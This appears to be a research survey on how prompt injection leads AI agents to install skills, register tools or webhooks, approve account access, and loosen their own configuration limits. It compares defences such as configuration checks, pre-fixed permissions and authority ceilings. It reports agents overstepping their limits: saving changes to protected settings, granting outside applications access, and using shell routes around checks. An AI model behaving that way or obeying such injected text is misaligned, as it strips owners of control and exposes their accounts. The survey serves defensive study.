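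*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that detect malicious skills rather than testing agents, but its collection includes 703 malicious skills found in the wild. Of these, 86.3% tell the agent to install malware disguised as software the skill needs. Criminals have therefore written many instructions meant to make an agent acquire something, although a person was usually deceived into installing the skill that carries them. The 86.3% figure mostly reflects one campaign, since two accounts published 81% of the skills, and it doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

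Guo and colleagues also generated malicious skills and kept the 3,214 whose attacks worked when a real coding agent loaded them. About 75.8% of the skills that relied on malicious instructions passed this test, compared with 94.5% of those that relied on malicious code. The generation system used failed attempts to improve later ones, so these percentages are not attack success rates in the usual sense.

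*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) tests whether the security mechanisms of coding agents work. Most of its published examples involve misuse of tools or records the agent already has, but one has the agent download and run outside code.

### Does any benchmark isolate acquisition?

CIK-Bench, LivePI and INFUSE do not report a separate success rate for injected text that makes an agent register a tool, install a skill or connect a service. *A2M* (2026) comes closer, because one of its attack goals is to make the agent add a new tool server to its own configuration.

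Existing benchmarks already contain most of what is needed to test whether prompt injection can make an agent acquire new capabilities. Wang and colleagues compare an agent's files before and after each planting attempt, and a new test could do the same for the agent's skills, servers, permitted senders and approval rules. Researchers would put a request for the malicious skill in an email or web page, rather than installing the skill themselves, and give the agent an unrelated task. They could then continue the same run into a later session to see whether the new skill did any harm, so they would not have to multiply rates from separate experiments.

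The test would also need runs without an injection. Since OpenClaw can find skills by itself, a new skill at the end of a run does not prove that the planted text caused it. INFUSE already runs each task with and without an attack. A further set of runs, in which the owner asks for a new skill, would show whether a defence blocks only injected requests or stops the agent from installing any skill at all.

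## Experiments on what agents change in their own configuration

In 2026, several research teams measured how often agents overstep or rewrite their own limits, and compared ways of stopping them. Hossain and Mahmud studied this most directly, by letting agents edit real settings in Dispach and recording what each agent tried to change and what it saved. The main experiment in the October version of their paper, *What May an Agent Change About Itself?*, uses ordinary requests with no attacker, so it measures how readily agents change their own limits rather than how often injections succeed.

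### Six protected settings

Hossain and Mahmud's rule lets an agent change what it can do, such as its tools, schedules and model settings, but not where it may act, who may reach it or how those limits are enforced. In Dispach, the rule protects six settings.

| Protected setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Folders the agent may write to | Where it may act |
| People who may send it messages | Who may reach it |
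| Network address where it accepts requests | Who may reach it |
| Source of the token that callers must present | Who may reach it |
| List of forbidden commands | Enforcement |
| Block on writing after reading untrusted text | Enforcement |

The configuration tool checks each change against the rule before saving it, which Hossain and Mahmud call a containment floor. It rejects every change to five of the settings, even one that would tighten the limit, because it can't always distinguish a narrower list or address from a wider one. For the setting that blocks writing after untrusted text, it rejects only the value that turns the block off.

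The tool also rejects requests from the owner, because a chat message doesn't prove who wrote it. The owner has to edit the file directly to change these settings. The rule is therefore a small authority ceiling, but only if the agent can't change the file another way.

### Ordinary requests

Hossain and Mahmud wrote eighteen requests. In six, the user named a protected setting and asked the agent to change it. In another six, the user described a goal that the agent could reach most easily by changing a protected setting. In one of these, the user wanted to call the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network, and the shortest way was to make the agent accept connections from other machines. In the remaining six, the user asked for legitimate changes, which tested whether a protection interfered with normal use.

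Every request also gave the agent permission to change its settings. When the pilot requests left out this permission, the model changed nothing, because the tool's description barred it from configuring things on its own initiative. The results therefore apply to agents whose users have already invited changes.

The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. In most conditions it handled each request six times, giving 36 cases for each kind of request. The table shows how often it saved a protected change, with the number of attempts in brackets where that differs from the number saved.

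| Condition | Requests describing a goal | Requests naming the setting |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt rule naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt rule describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Prompt rule with both | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check, not mentioned to the model | 0 of 36 (3) | 0 of 36 (23) |
| Check, with the protected settings listed | 0 of 35 (0) | 0 of 36 (25) |

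With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected change on 25 of 72 requests (35%). Llama 3.2, a much smaller open model with three billion parameters, did so on 7 of 12.

The agents were mostly doing what the user had asked. The study was prompted by an incident in which an agent gave itself write access to the home directory, but GPT-5.6 Luna never repeated this in 24 attempts at a similar request. Hossain and Mahmud call the behaviour compliance rather than initiative. When the model had permission, it took the most direct route to the user's goal, which sometimes meant loosening a restriction.

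### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt worked when it used the same kind of language as the user's request. The rule that named the six settings stopped every request that named them, but had no effect on requests that described a goal. The rule that described forbidden effects, such as wider network access, did the reverse. Combining the two rules reduced saved changes from 12 of 36 without protection to 4 of 36 in the same run.

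Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares the rule with the words of the request, not with the result of the change. The pattern appeared in both of their main runs, and a difference of 0 against 17 is very unlikely to be chance. But each group of 36 cases comes from only six requests, so a single request can account for much of a result. For example, six of the ten changes that got past the rule naming the settings came from one request about an access token. The same rule didn't help Llama, which saved a protected change in 8 of 11 cases with it and 7 of 12 without it.

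Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, also found that agents respond strongly to explicit wording. They gave coding agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions the user had not authorised. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what it could touch, but did in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. The rate also depended on the harness. Across the full benchmark, it ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in three harnesses that let agents act freely, and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Users rarely write out these limits, so a test that includes them can make an agent look more careful than it is.

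### Attempts and outcomes

With the check in place, the two models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases. None of these changes were saved, which the code guarantees because the tool never saves a change it refuses. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted a protected change in 36% of its cases with the check, about as often as with no protection, so the check blocked changes but did not reduce how often the model attempted them.

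A prompt rule, when it works, stops the model from trying to edit the file. This matters if the agent later gets another way to edit it, because a model that keeps trying may then succeed.

Hossain and Mahmud took the idea of counting both attempted and completed actions from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), which tested two older open models in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on each transfer. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. This gap may have little to do with the model. The bank seems to have blocked forbidden transfers in half of these cases and allowed them in the other half, so a model that tried equally often in both halves would complete half as many as it attempted.

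Counting attempts also shows when a test didn't exercise the defense. Dispach comes with an injection test of six hostile web pages. In three runs on two models, no attack succeeded, but neither model attempted a harmful action, so the check had nothing to block. Hossain and Mahmud did not otherwise test how a model responds to injected text, so they have no evidence of the check stopping an injection.

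### What the check leaves open

The check deliberately lets an agent enable new tools, so it would not refuse an injected instruction to enable one. It also accepts changes to the agent's channels and tool providers if the new value contains no protected setting. It would refuse an injected instruction to add a stranger to the list of permitted senders, which resembles what happened in Zenity's attack on OpenClaw. But most of the attacks on coding agents added an MCP server or pre-approved commands, and a check of this kind would still allow much of that.

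The shell is still the clearest gap because it lets an agent rewrite the configuration file directly. Under Hossain and Mahmud's rule, an ability that lets an agent change its limits by another route should count as a limit itself, but they have not applied this rule to the shell. Dispach could close this route by repeating the check when it loads the file, but it doesn't do that yet.

They also looked for other gaps by putting seventeen changes through the tool without a model. The tool saved eight, and of these only the ones that enabled or pre-approved the shell could loosen a limit. They then gave GPT-5.6 Luna seventeen requests designed to get around the check. Without protection, the model saved a protected change in 31 of 51 cases. With the check, it attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 cases and saved none, though on one request it opened the shell route through a change that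 the check allows.

The check had little visible effect on normal use. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 21 of 36 legitimate changes without protection, 22 of 35 with one version of the check, and 20 of 32 with the other. The rates are low mainly because the model often got the configuration format wrong, so they are a poor measure of small declines caused by the check.

A smaller experiment tested an agent that could lift its own restriction. In Dispach's read-only mode, the agent has five reading tools and a switch to a mode with more tools. On 24 tasks that began with reading or needed no action, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 91.7% with the switch and 100% without it. It made only four errors in 48 cases, all by using the switch when it should have done nothing, but they suggest that an agent may leave a restricted mode simply because the option is available.

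Hossain and Mahmud also demonstrated how an injection can persist in memory. Dispach saves past conversations so that later sessions can search them. After the agent had read a poisoned page, a version of Dispach that saved everything returned the injected text in all three test searches. The real version doesn't save tool output or any reply written after reading untrusted content, and it returned the injected text in none of the searches. The demonstration ran without a model, so it shows what the storage rules remove but not how an agent would behave.

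### Fixing permissions before the agent reads anything

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested injections. Their system, CapScope, decides what a coding agent may do before the agent reads any file that an attacker could have written. A language model sees only the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a list of permissions and stores it outside the model's context. Text that the agent reads later can change what it tries to do but can't add to the list.

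Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a test of the details, such as whether a file is in the source folder. A call to tool t with arguments a runs only if the agent holds a permission for which

effect(t) = e and φ(a) is true

CapScope also divides the permissions among several agents. A coordinating agent hands out the work, one agent runs the tests, another edits the code and a fourth checks the result. If D is the full list for the task and R is what the coordinator requests for a helper, the helper receives

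{r ∈ R : r is no broader than some d ∈ D}

The agent that runs the tests can therefore work without permission to edit source code. If an injection hidden in the test output persuades it to try, CapScope blocks the edit. A single permission list shared by all the agents would have to allow the edit, because one of them has to edit source code to fix the bug.

Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs with injections in five places: the README file, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a comment in the code and the test output. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs, all with the model Qwen3.5-Flash. The injections asked for plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running a program in the project.

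| Rules | Injected action carried out | Repair completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped because the injected actions looked like normal project work. The shared list's improvement over the fixed list came from tailoring permissions to the task. The further drop from 33 to 3 came from CapScope's full design, including separate permissions for each agent. The model attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so most of the protection came from refusals.

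All three remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the coordinating agent usually read. Bouras and colleagues say such failures happened because permissions were broader than the work required, and because injected text influenced how the coordinator described a helper's job, which affected the permissions the helper received. Even then, the helper could get only permissions already on the task's list.

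CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the file that needed fixing. In another two, the agent running the tests found the right edit, but it never reached an agent that could make it. The other three repairs worked but ran out of time.

CapScope more than doubled the average run time, although five runs that hit the 15-minute limit inflate that figure. The median was 208 seconds. In many of the slower runs, the agent repeatedly tried an action that CapScope had already refused.

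A user could end those repetitions or approve a permission that the prediction had missed, but the experiment allowed no approvals. Approvals also carry a risk. In *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repository content led coding agents to request a targeted reusable permission in 58% of test instances, though any harm depended on the user approving the request.

Bouras and colleagues didn't test injections that change an agent's own settings. CapScope should block an edit to a list of MCP servers during an ordinary repair, because the repair doesn't need that edit. But a permitted command can run other project code that could edit the list without another check, so CapScope still needs a sandbox.

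### Browser agents that granted access

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) directly tested whether injection can make agents acquire new capabilities. Its browser agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 and worked on simulated websites where the user was logged in. Varonis's agent Pinchy had refused a suspicious consent screen, but in Hossen's main experiment, unprotected agents approved the consent screen in all 53 attacks that used one.

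In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and text on the page led the agent to give an outside application access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish setup work, and the page led it to register a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends account data. The agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 unprotected runs. When harmless text replaced the injection, the agent did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

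Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise such access, but the agent still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks worked on another version of the website, which labelled the injected text as untrusted and used standard consent wording on the screen. The result depended heavily on wording, as it did with Hossain and Mahmud's prompt rules, although the two websites also differed in other ways.

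The protection that worked was a check by the service itself. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the access named in the user's task, and it rejected requests for anything else. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for that access.

The check blocked 53 attacks involving a consent screen, but in 49 of them the agent's final answer still recommended approving the access. A user who took that advice could grant the access by hand.

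Hossen's main experiment used one direct, easily visible injection per scenario. The perfect success rate doesn't apply to every injection, since a less direct one in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs and on GPT-5.4 in none. The check also requires a service that can identify its client as an agent and receive the list from a source that the agent's web pages can't influence.

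### Comparing the protections

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, tested a policy that material an agent reads may inform its work but can't authorise an action. They compared stating the policy in the prompt with enforcing it through AIRGuard, which checks each tool call against the user's task before it runs. On coding, file-management, finance, legal and telecom tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, attacks succeeded 22% of the time without protection, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with AIRGuard. The agent completed 86% of harmless tasks both without protection and with the policy in the prompt, but 75% with AIRGuard.

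| Protection | What it stopped | What got through | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Requests in the rule's own terms; a minority of injected actions | Requests in other terms; 7 of 10 injected access grants in Hossen's harder test | Little or none measured |
| Check when saving settings (Hossain and Mahmud) | All 65 attempts to change six settings | New tools, including a shell | No clear effect |
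| Check on every action (AIRGuard) | Most attacks | Mainly actions it failed to recognise as risky | 86% to 75% of harmless tasks completed |
| Permissions fixed beforehand (CapScope) | The injected action in all but 3 of 75 runs | Actions within the agent's permissions | 72 to 68 of 75 repairs; twice the time |
| Permissions fixed beforehand (Hossen) | All 70 injected requests | Nothing in the test | None when the user named the access |

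These results are not enough to rank the protections, because the researchers used different models, tasks and attacks. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. Qin and colleagues found that enforcing a policy outside the model worked much better than stating it in the prompt, and so did Hossen.

Hossain and Mahmud's enforced check compares a change with a short list of dangerous settings. It doesn't have to judge whether there is an attack, but someone has to put every dangerous setting on the list. OpenClaw's developers had trouble doing this before they switched to listing what an agent may change. AIRGuard covers many more actions but has to estimate how risky some of them are. Fixed permissions avoid the need for such estimates during the task, but a person or system has to predict what the task will need.

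This prediction is hardest when the user wants the agent to extend itself. CIK-Bench's file protection blocked most legitimate changes along with the malicious ones. Hossen's check has a milder version of this problem, since it would refuse a webhook from a genuine setup guide if the user asked the agent to follow the guide without naming the address. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving an agent's permissions from the developer's task, but warns that software documentation often contains real commands. A user who asks an agent to set up a new project may well want it to install whatever the documentation lists, and the permissions would then have to cover packages and servers the user has never heard of. CapScope's five small bug fixes didn't test this difficulty.

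## Does least privilege miss this attack?

CapScope and Hossen's check both apply the principle of least privilege by fixing an agent's permissions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Whether the principle also covers an agent that can give itself new tools depends largely on whether the agent's privileges include only what it may do now or also what it could obtain with its current permissions.

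### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under least privilege, a design principle from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975; reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017), every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

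The same list includes complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. A system that stores the result of an earlier check to save time has to update it when someone's authority changes. Another principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys for a protected action, so that different people or programs can hold them.

Least privilege limits a program to the permissions it needs, but the program can still use one of those permissions on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

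According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the system's staff, and no way to specify which it was using. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, not the others in the directory. Hardy's solution was a "capability," which here means an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. To overwrite the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it.

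An agent that follows injected text is a confused deputy too. In CurXecute, the developer gave the agent permission to write files, but a stranger's Slack message determined what it wrote. Hossen also tested a case in which the user asked the agent to approve an application's access to one account, but a web page made the same request for a different account. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none. The task required the power to approve access, so removing that power would have prevented the mistake but also made the task impossible.

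### Whether a right can spread

A program's current permissions don't settle what it can do later if it can use them to obtain more. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. They describe a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table when certain conditions hold. For example, a file's owner can give another user the right to read it. In similar notation, a command that lets an agent enable a tool would be:

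if *edit* is in (agent, settings), enter *use* into (agent, tool)

The "safety problem" is to decide whether some sequence of commands could give a program a right it doesn't have now. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for every system. Their proof doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system, and they gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, though they called such systems "not terribly realistic".

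Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected an error in a proof about how hard the problem is for these one-change systems. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes another system from 1976, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

If an agent's settings file can enable only tools from a known list, a reviewer can check each one. If the agent can install any package, or write and run its own programs, there is no finite list to check. The theorem is a good reason to limit what an agent can acquire instead of trying to predict it, although it doesn't make any particular agent impossible to analyse.

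The computer scientist Mark Miller distinguishes permission from authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, traces the informal definitions to his thesis. In an example Karp (2026) gives in a mailing-list discussion, someone has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response. That person also has the authority to make the update, because they can cause it.

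Drossopoulou and colleagues also distinguish current limits from eventual ones. An agent that can edit its settings may have few permissions now and many more after the next edit.

How the programs behave matters too. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that consider only how access rights are arranged. For instance, an agent that can write directly to its settings file can change anything in it, while an agent that has to use a configuration tool can change only what the tool accepts. A diagram of which programs can reach the settings file could make these agents look equally powerful. The containment floor in Dispach relies on this difference.

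### A worked example

A hypothetical agent has three tools, which read email, search the web and save notes. It is also allowed to edit a settings file that can enable any of forty more tools. A list of its current permissions has four entries: the three tools and the right to edit settings.

To find its reachable authority, start with the current permissions, R₀, and repeatedly add whatever they let the agent obtain:

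Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {everything that a permission in Rₙ can enable}

R₀ has 4 members. The right to edit settings adds 40, so R₁ has 44. If none of the new tools can enable anything else, the calculation ends there.

| Agent's set-up | Current permissions | Reachable authority |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools only | 3 | 3 |
| Three tools and a settings editor | 4 | 44 |
| The same, but the editor can enable only five tools | 4 | 9 |

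A reviewer who checks only the current permissions sees one extra entry in the second set-up, but the agent can reach more than ten times as much as that set-up lists.

The totals are only a rough guide to danger. Forty calculators would be less dangerous than one shell, and if one of the forty tools is a shell, 44 is only a minimum. The totals also don't reflect who can instruct the agent. If the settings file lists the people who may message the agent, an injection could add a stranger to that list, who could then use everything the agent can reach, with no change in the number of tools.

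Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none is harmful alone. For example, an agent could leak a private file by reading it with one tool and sending it with another. Adding 40 tools to the original three raises the number of possible pairs from 3 to 903.

Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of defences should measure both how often agents obey injected instructions and how much harm agents could do with the authority they can reach by obeying. They found no standard benchmark that measures both.

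### How a review can miss self-extension

Many checks on agents evaluate one tool call at a time. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), for example, counts an injection as successful if untrusted text leads the agent to make an unauthorised call and the call runs. An injected change to the settings could count as a violation under this definition. But if the change goes through, the new tool may then be on the permitted list, and a check that uses only that list will not flag later calls to it.

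Surapani and colleagues found a similar limit in three reference set-ups: MCP servers with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an invented workflow between two organisations. None of them restricts what an agent can learn by combining permitted calls. Bedrock checks the permissions for every call, but it doesn't take the surrounding workflow into account.

Self-extending agents have been called a moving target, partly because the owner's approval of an earlier configuration can let each later call pass its check.

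Definitions of privilege escalation can also exclude this attack. In ordinary computing, escalation usually means getting access that the system was supposed to withhold, as when a user exploits a bug to gain an administrator's powers. By this definition, the OpenClaw chat backdoor was not an escalation, since the agent was allowed to add chat integrations. OpenClaw's security policy similarly excluded injections that bypassed no check.

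*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege to agents in detail but assumes that each agent's tool list stays fixed. PRISM removes tools from an agent in a sandbox to see which ones the agent needs for each type of task. On three benchmarks, it reduced the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

Luo and colleagues measure the remaining danger as a "blast radius", the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after getting in through one tool:

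BR(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

Here m is the list of granted tools, e is the tool the attacker enters through, and H is the set of high-risk tools. Reach(e, m) follows connections between tools, such as one tool's output supplying a password that another needs. PRISM reduced the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%.

This calculation considers chains of calls, but only among the tools in m. Luo and colleagues assume that an agent can't call a tool nobody has granted it, whatever an attacker tries. That is reasonable if the agent can't change m. In the worked example, however, the agent could enable the forty extra tools, and the calculation would leave them all out. To include them, it would have to let m change during the attack.

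### Changing the set-up is a privilege too

A defender of least privilege can reply that letting the agent edit its settings already violated the principle, because an agent that summarises email doesn't need that right. Removing that right reduces the reachable authority in the example from 44 to 3.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper partly supports this reply. Its glossary includes hierarchical control, a scheme in which each authorisation has another that controls who may change it. An agent that can edit its own permissions therefore holds a second, more powerful kind of authorisation. But the glossary also defines a program's "domain" as the objects it can currently access directly, and a review based on that definition would produce the shorter list.

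Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define escalation in a way that does include the attack. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions needed to carry out a user's request, q. An action τ is an escalation if

τ ∉ T_q

whether or not the agent has permission for it. Summarising a document doesn't require a new Telegram integration, so adding one is an escalation. The difficulty is in finding T_q. Ji and colleagues define it as what an all-knowing judge would choose, and acknowledge that a defender often doesn't know it in advance.

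The reply is right about the principle. If privileges include the power to obtain more privileges, least privilege covers self-extension, and a review that counts four entries in the worked example has misapplied the principle. But this does not help much when an agent needs that power for its work.

### When adding tools is the job

Some people choose an agent because it can extend itself. OpenClaw users can ask the agent to add a new chat service, and developers expect coding agents to install packages and connect servers. For these users, changing its own setup is part of the agent's job, so least privilege allows it.

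A more precise permission can help. Hossen defines a permission for a consent screen by its application, account and scope, and a permission for a webhook by its address. But someone who asks an agent to find a tool for reading scanned documents can't name those details beforehand, because they don't know which tool the agent will choose.

The owner could also allow changes only while setting up the agent. However, agents often read documentation during setup, and the February 2026 attack on Kiro used a web page that looked like documentation.

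Separation of privilege suits this problem better. The agent can find a tool and propose the change, but a person must approve it. Bouras and colleagues designed CapScope to allow this by having the user approve a single additional permission through a route the model doesn't control.

Surapani and colleagues argue, however, that a bare "allow this action?" prompt turns the person into a confused deputy, because it doesn't show what authority the person is lending. They recommend showing the operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. For a new MCP server, the prompt could show the command that starts it and the web page that suggested it.

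### When one tool can do almost anything

A shell is only one entry on a list of permissions, but it may let an agent rewrite its own settings, as in Dispach. If a developer removes the settings editor and leaves such a shell, the list gets shorter, but the agent can still reach just as much. In the worked example, removing the settings editor reduces both counts to three only because none of the other tools can edit the file.

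Broad permission to write files causes the same problem. The compiler in Hardy's story needed to write one statistics file, but the staff gave it permission to write to a whole directory. Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct until they added that permission. Cursor's agent could write most files in a project, including the agent's own MCP settings.

Least privilege can still work for a shell if the designer limits what the shell can affect instead of how many tools the agent has. For example, an operating-system sandbox can let the shell write to the source folder but block it from changing the settings file or using the network. The sandbox also applies to any program the agent writes and runs, even one that nobody has reviewed, so the designer doesn't have to list everything the agent might create.

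### Authority ceilings

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a similar limit for agents that change while they work. When a user authorises an agent, the grant fixes a ceiling, B, which is the set of effects the agent may cause under that grant. A monitor outside the agent's control decides how much of B is active. If the proposed authority at time t is P′ₜ, the monitor allows

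Pₜ = P′ₜ ∩ B

Any authority outside B is excluded. The agent can give up authority freely, and it can gain authority within B if it meets conditions in the grant, such as passing tests. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

The ceiling limits effects, so an agent can still add new tools that stay within it. Suppose the ceiling allows an agent to read a project's files but not send anything over the network. The agent could add a document reader that runs on the user's computer, but the monitor would block one that uploads documents to an outside service.

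Zhang and Zhang also consider schemes that give an agent more autonomy as it builds a record of success. They accept this up to a fixed limit but object to letting the record raise the limit, because the agent helps produce its own record. An attacker who controls the agent could have it pass the required tests and then use the extra authority.

Their proof that the ceiling holds compares what an action appears to do with what it really does. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor recognises in action a, and let Eff(S, a) be its actual effects when the agent and its surroundings are in state S. If the monitor checks every protected effect and never overlooks one, then

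Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

CurXecute shows how the first part could fail. The agent asked to save a file, but saving it also made Cursor start a program. A monitor that detected only the file edit would have let the program start. To prevent this, the monitor would have to account for what saving that file does, or check programs that the harness starts as well as the agent's own calls.

A ceiling on the agent's authority could stop the OpenClaw backdoor by excluding new chat integrations. But the ceiling is the same whoever is giving the agent instructions, so if it allowed the integration, the stranger could use any authority the agent had, including its access to the owner's files.

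Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose, because a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. They have not measured how often either happens.

### Renewing authorisation after a change

A user may want to reconsider a grant when an agent changes, even if the agent stays below its ceiling. Zhang and Zhang therefore include in each grant a list of the changes it can survive. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. They identify six kinds of change to watch for:

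| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions or model | The agent saves a new rule in its memory |
| Capabilities | It gains a tool or a password |
| Delegation | It creates a helper agent |
| Stage of the task | It moves from editing code to publishing it |
| Trusted material | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction |
| Enforcement | An approval rule or sandbox becomes weaker |

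The stage of the task can matter even when the agent stays the same, because publishing code has consequences that editing it does not.

This would work well for OpenClaw. If adding a chat integration suspended the grant, the agent would not carry out protected actions for the stranger until the owner renewed the grant. The renewal would have to happen outside the new chat, or the stranger could approve it. CurXecute is harder because Cursor started the new server as soon as the agent saved the settings. Requesting approval at the agent's next action would have been too late, so the system would have to treat starting the server as a protected action.

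Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its model, system prompt, tools and memory, so that any change invalidates them. Zhang and Zhang warn that exact matching would also reject many harmless changes. For example, an agent might need authorisation again after saving a note about its owner's preferences. Tracking only the tool list would interrupt the owner less often but would miss changes to instructions, helpers and checks. A provider can also change what a tool does without changing its name.

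*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies the idea to pending approvals. The system gives an agent's authority a new version number whenever that authority changes. In one example, the system approves and queues a trade under version 41. Before the trade goes through, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, so the system rejects the old approval. Shajari tested such rejections with a simulated broker and does not claim that the results apply outside trading. A coding harness could similarly cancel pending approvals when an agent's tools change.

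All these systems risk asking the user too often. PRISM needed the user's confirmation in only 6.8% of sessions, but it chose tools from a known list before each session began. This figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that look for new tools while they work.

### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, users and programs cannot change the rules that restrict them. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which labels every agent, tool and database and records how information moves between them. Its rules can block an action, allow it or refer it to the user. An administrator could, for example, forbid settings changes prompted by a Slack message or a shared document. That rule would cover both the Cursor and OpenClaw attacks if SEAgent checked every way the agent could change the settings.

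In Ji and colleagues' tests on the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks, SEAgent stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But these benchmarks don't test whether an agent can add a new tool. Ji and colleagues also assume that all tools come from a trusted supplier, but an MCP server that an agent adds because of injected text may belong to the attacker. SEAgent could refuse any tool without a label, but then the agent couldn't use a legitimate new tool until someone labelled it.

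Strict rules about outside text can also get in the way of legitimate tasks. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent should need fresh authorisation to write anything after reading untrusted material. Coding agents constantly read files and web pages before they edit code, so this rule could interrupt much of their work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* points out that an agent can't ignore everything it reads when choosing an action, because legitimate tasks often depend on information it finds along the way.

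### Least agency and the Rule of Two

OWASP's December 2025 list of agent risks introduced a broader principle called least agency, under which an agent should have only as much autonomy as its task needs. This principle treats permission to change a setting as separate from permission to change it without asking. For example, an OpenClaw agent could prepare a new chat integration and leave the owner to activate it. But least agency is advice to designers, so someone still has to decide how much autonomy a task needs and enforce the limit.

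Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is more specific. During one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under human supervision or another reliable check. The agents in the Cursor and OpenClaw cases had all three, so the rule would have required supervision for both. Supervision would have helped only if the supervisor could act before the change took effect, and Cursor's approval step did not ensure that.

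The rule is less reliable if an agent can extend itself. Suppose an agent can read web pages and change its settings but has no access to private data. It has only two of the three properties, so it passes. An injection could then lead it to connect a service that holds private data, giving it all three. An injected settings change could also affect a later session. If the owner doesn't know the settings now include an attacker's server, they may think the new session has no untrusted input. To apply the rule safely, a designer would have to count the properties the agent could acquire as well as those it already has.

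### Which repairs would have covered the two attacks

The table compares what the repairs would do against the Cursor and OpenClaw attacks, based on how the attacks and repairs work rather than on tests.

| Repair | CurXecute | OpenClaw chat backdoor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right to change the set-up | Covered, if no other tool can edit the settings | Covered, if no other tool can edit the settings | The agent can't extend itself |
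| Authority ceiling | Covered, if the monitor knows that saving the file starts a program | Covered, if the ceiling excludes new integrations | Choosing a ceiling that is neither too high nor too low |
| New authorisation after a change | Covered, if Cursor asks before starting the server | Covered, if the owner renews the grant outside the new chat | More interruptions |
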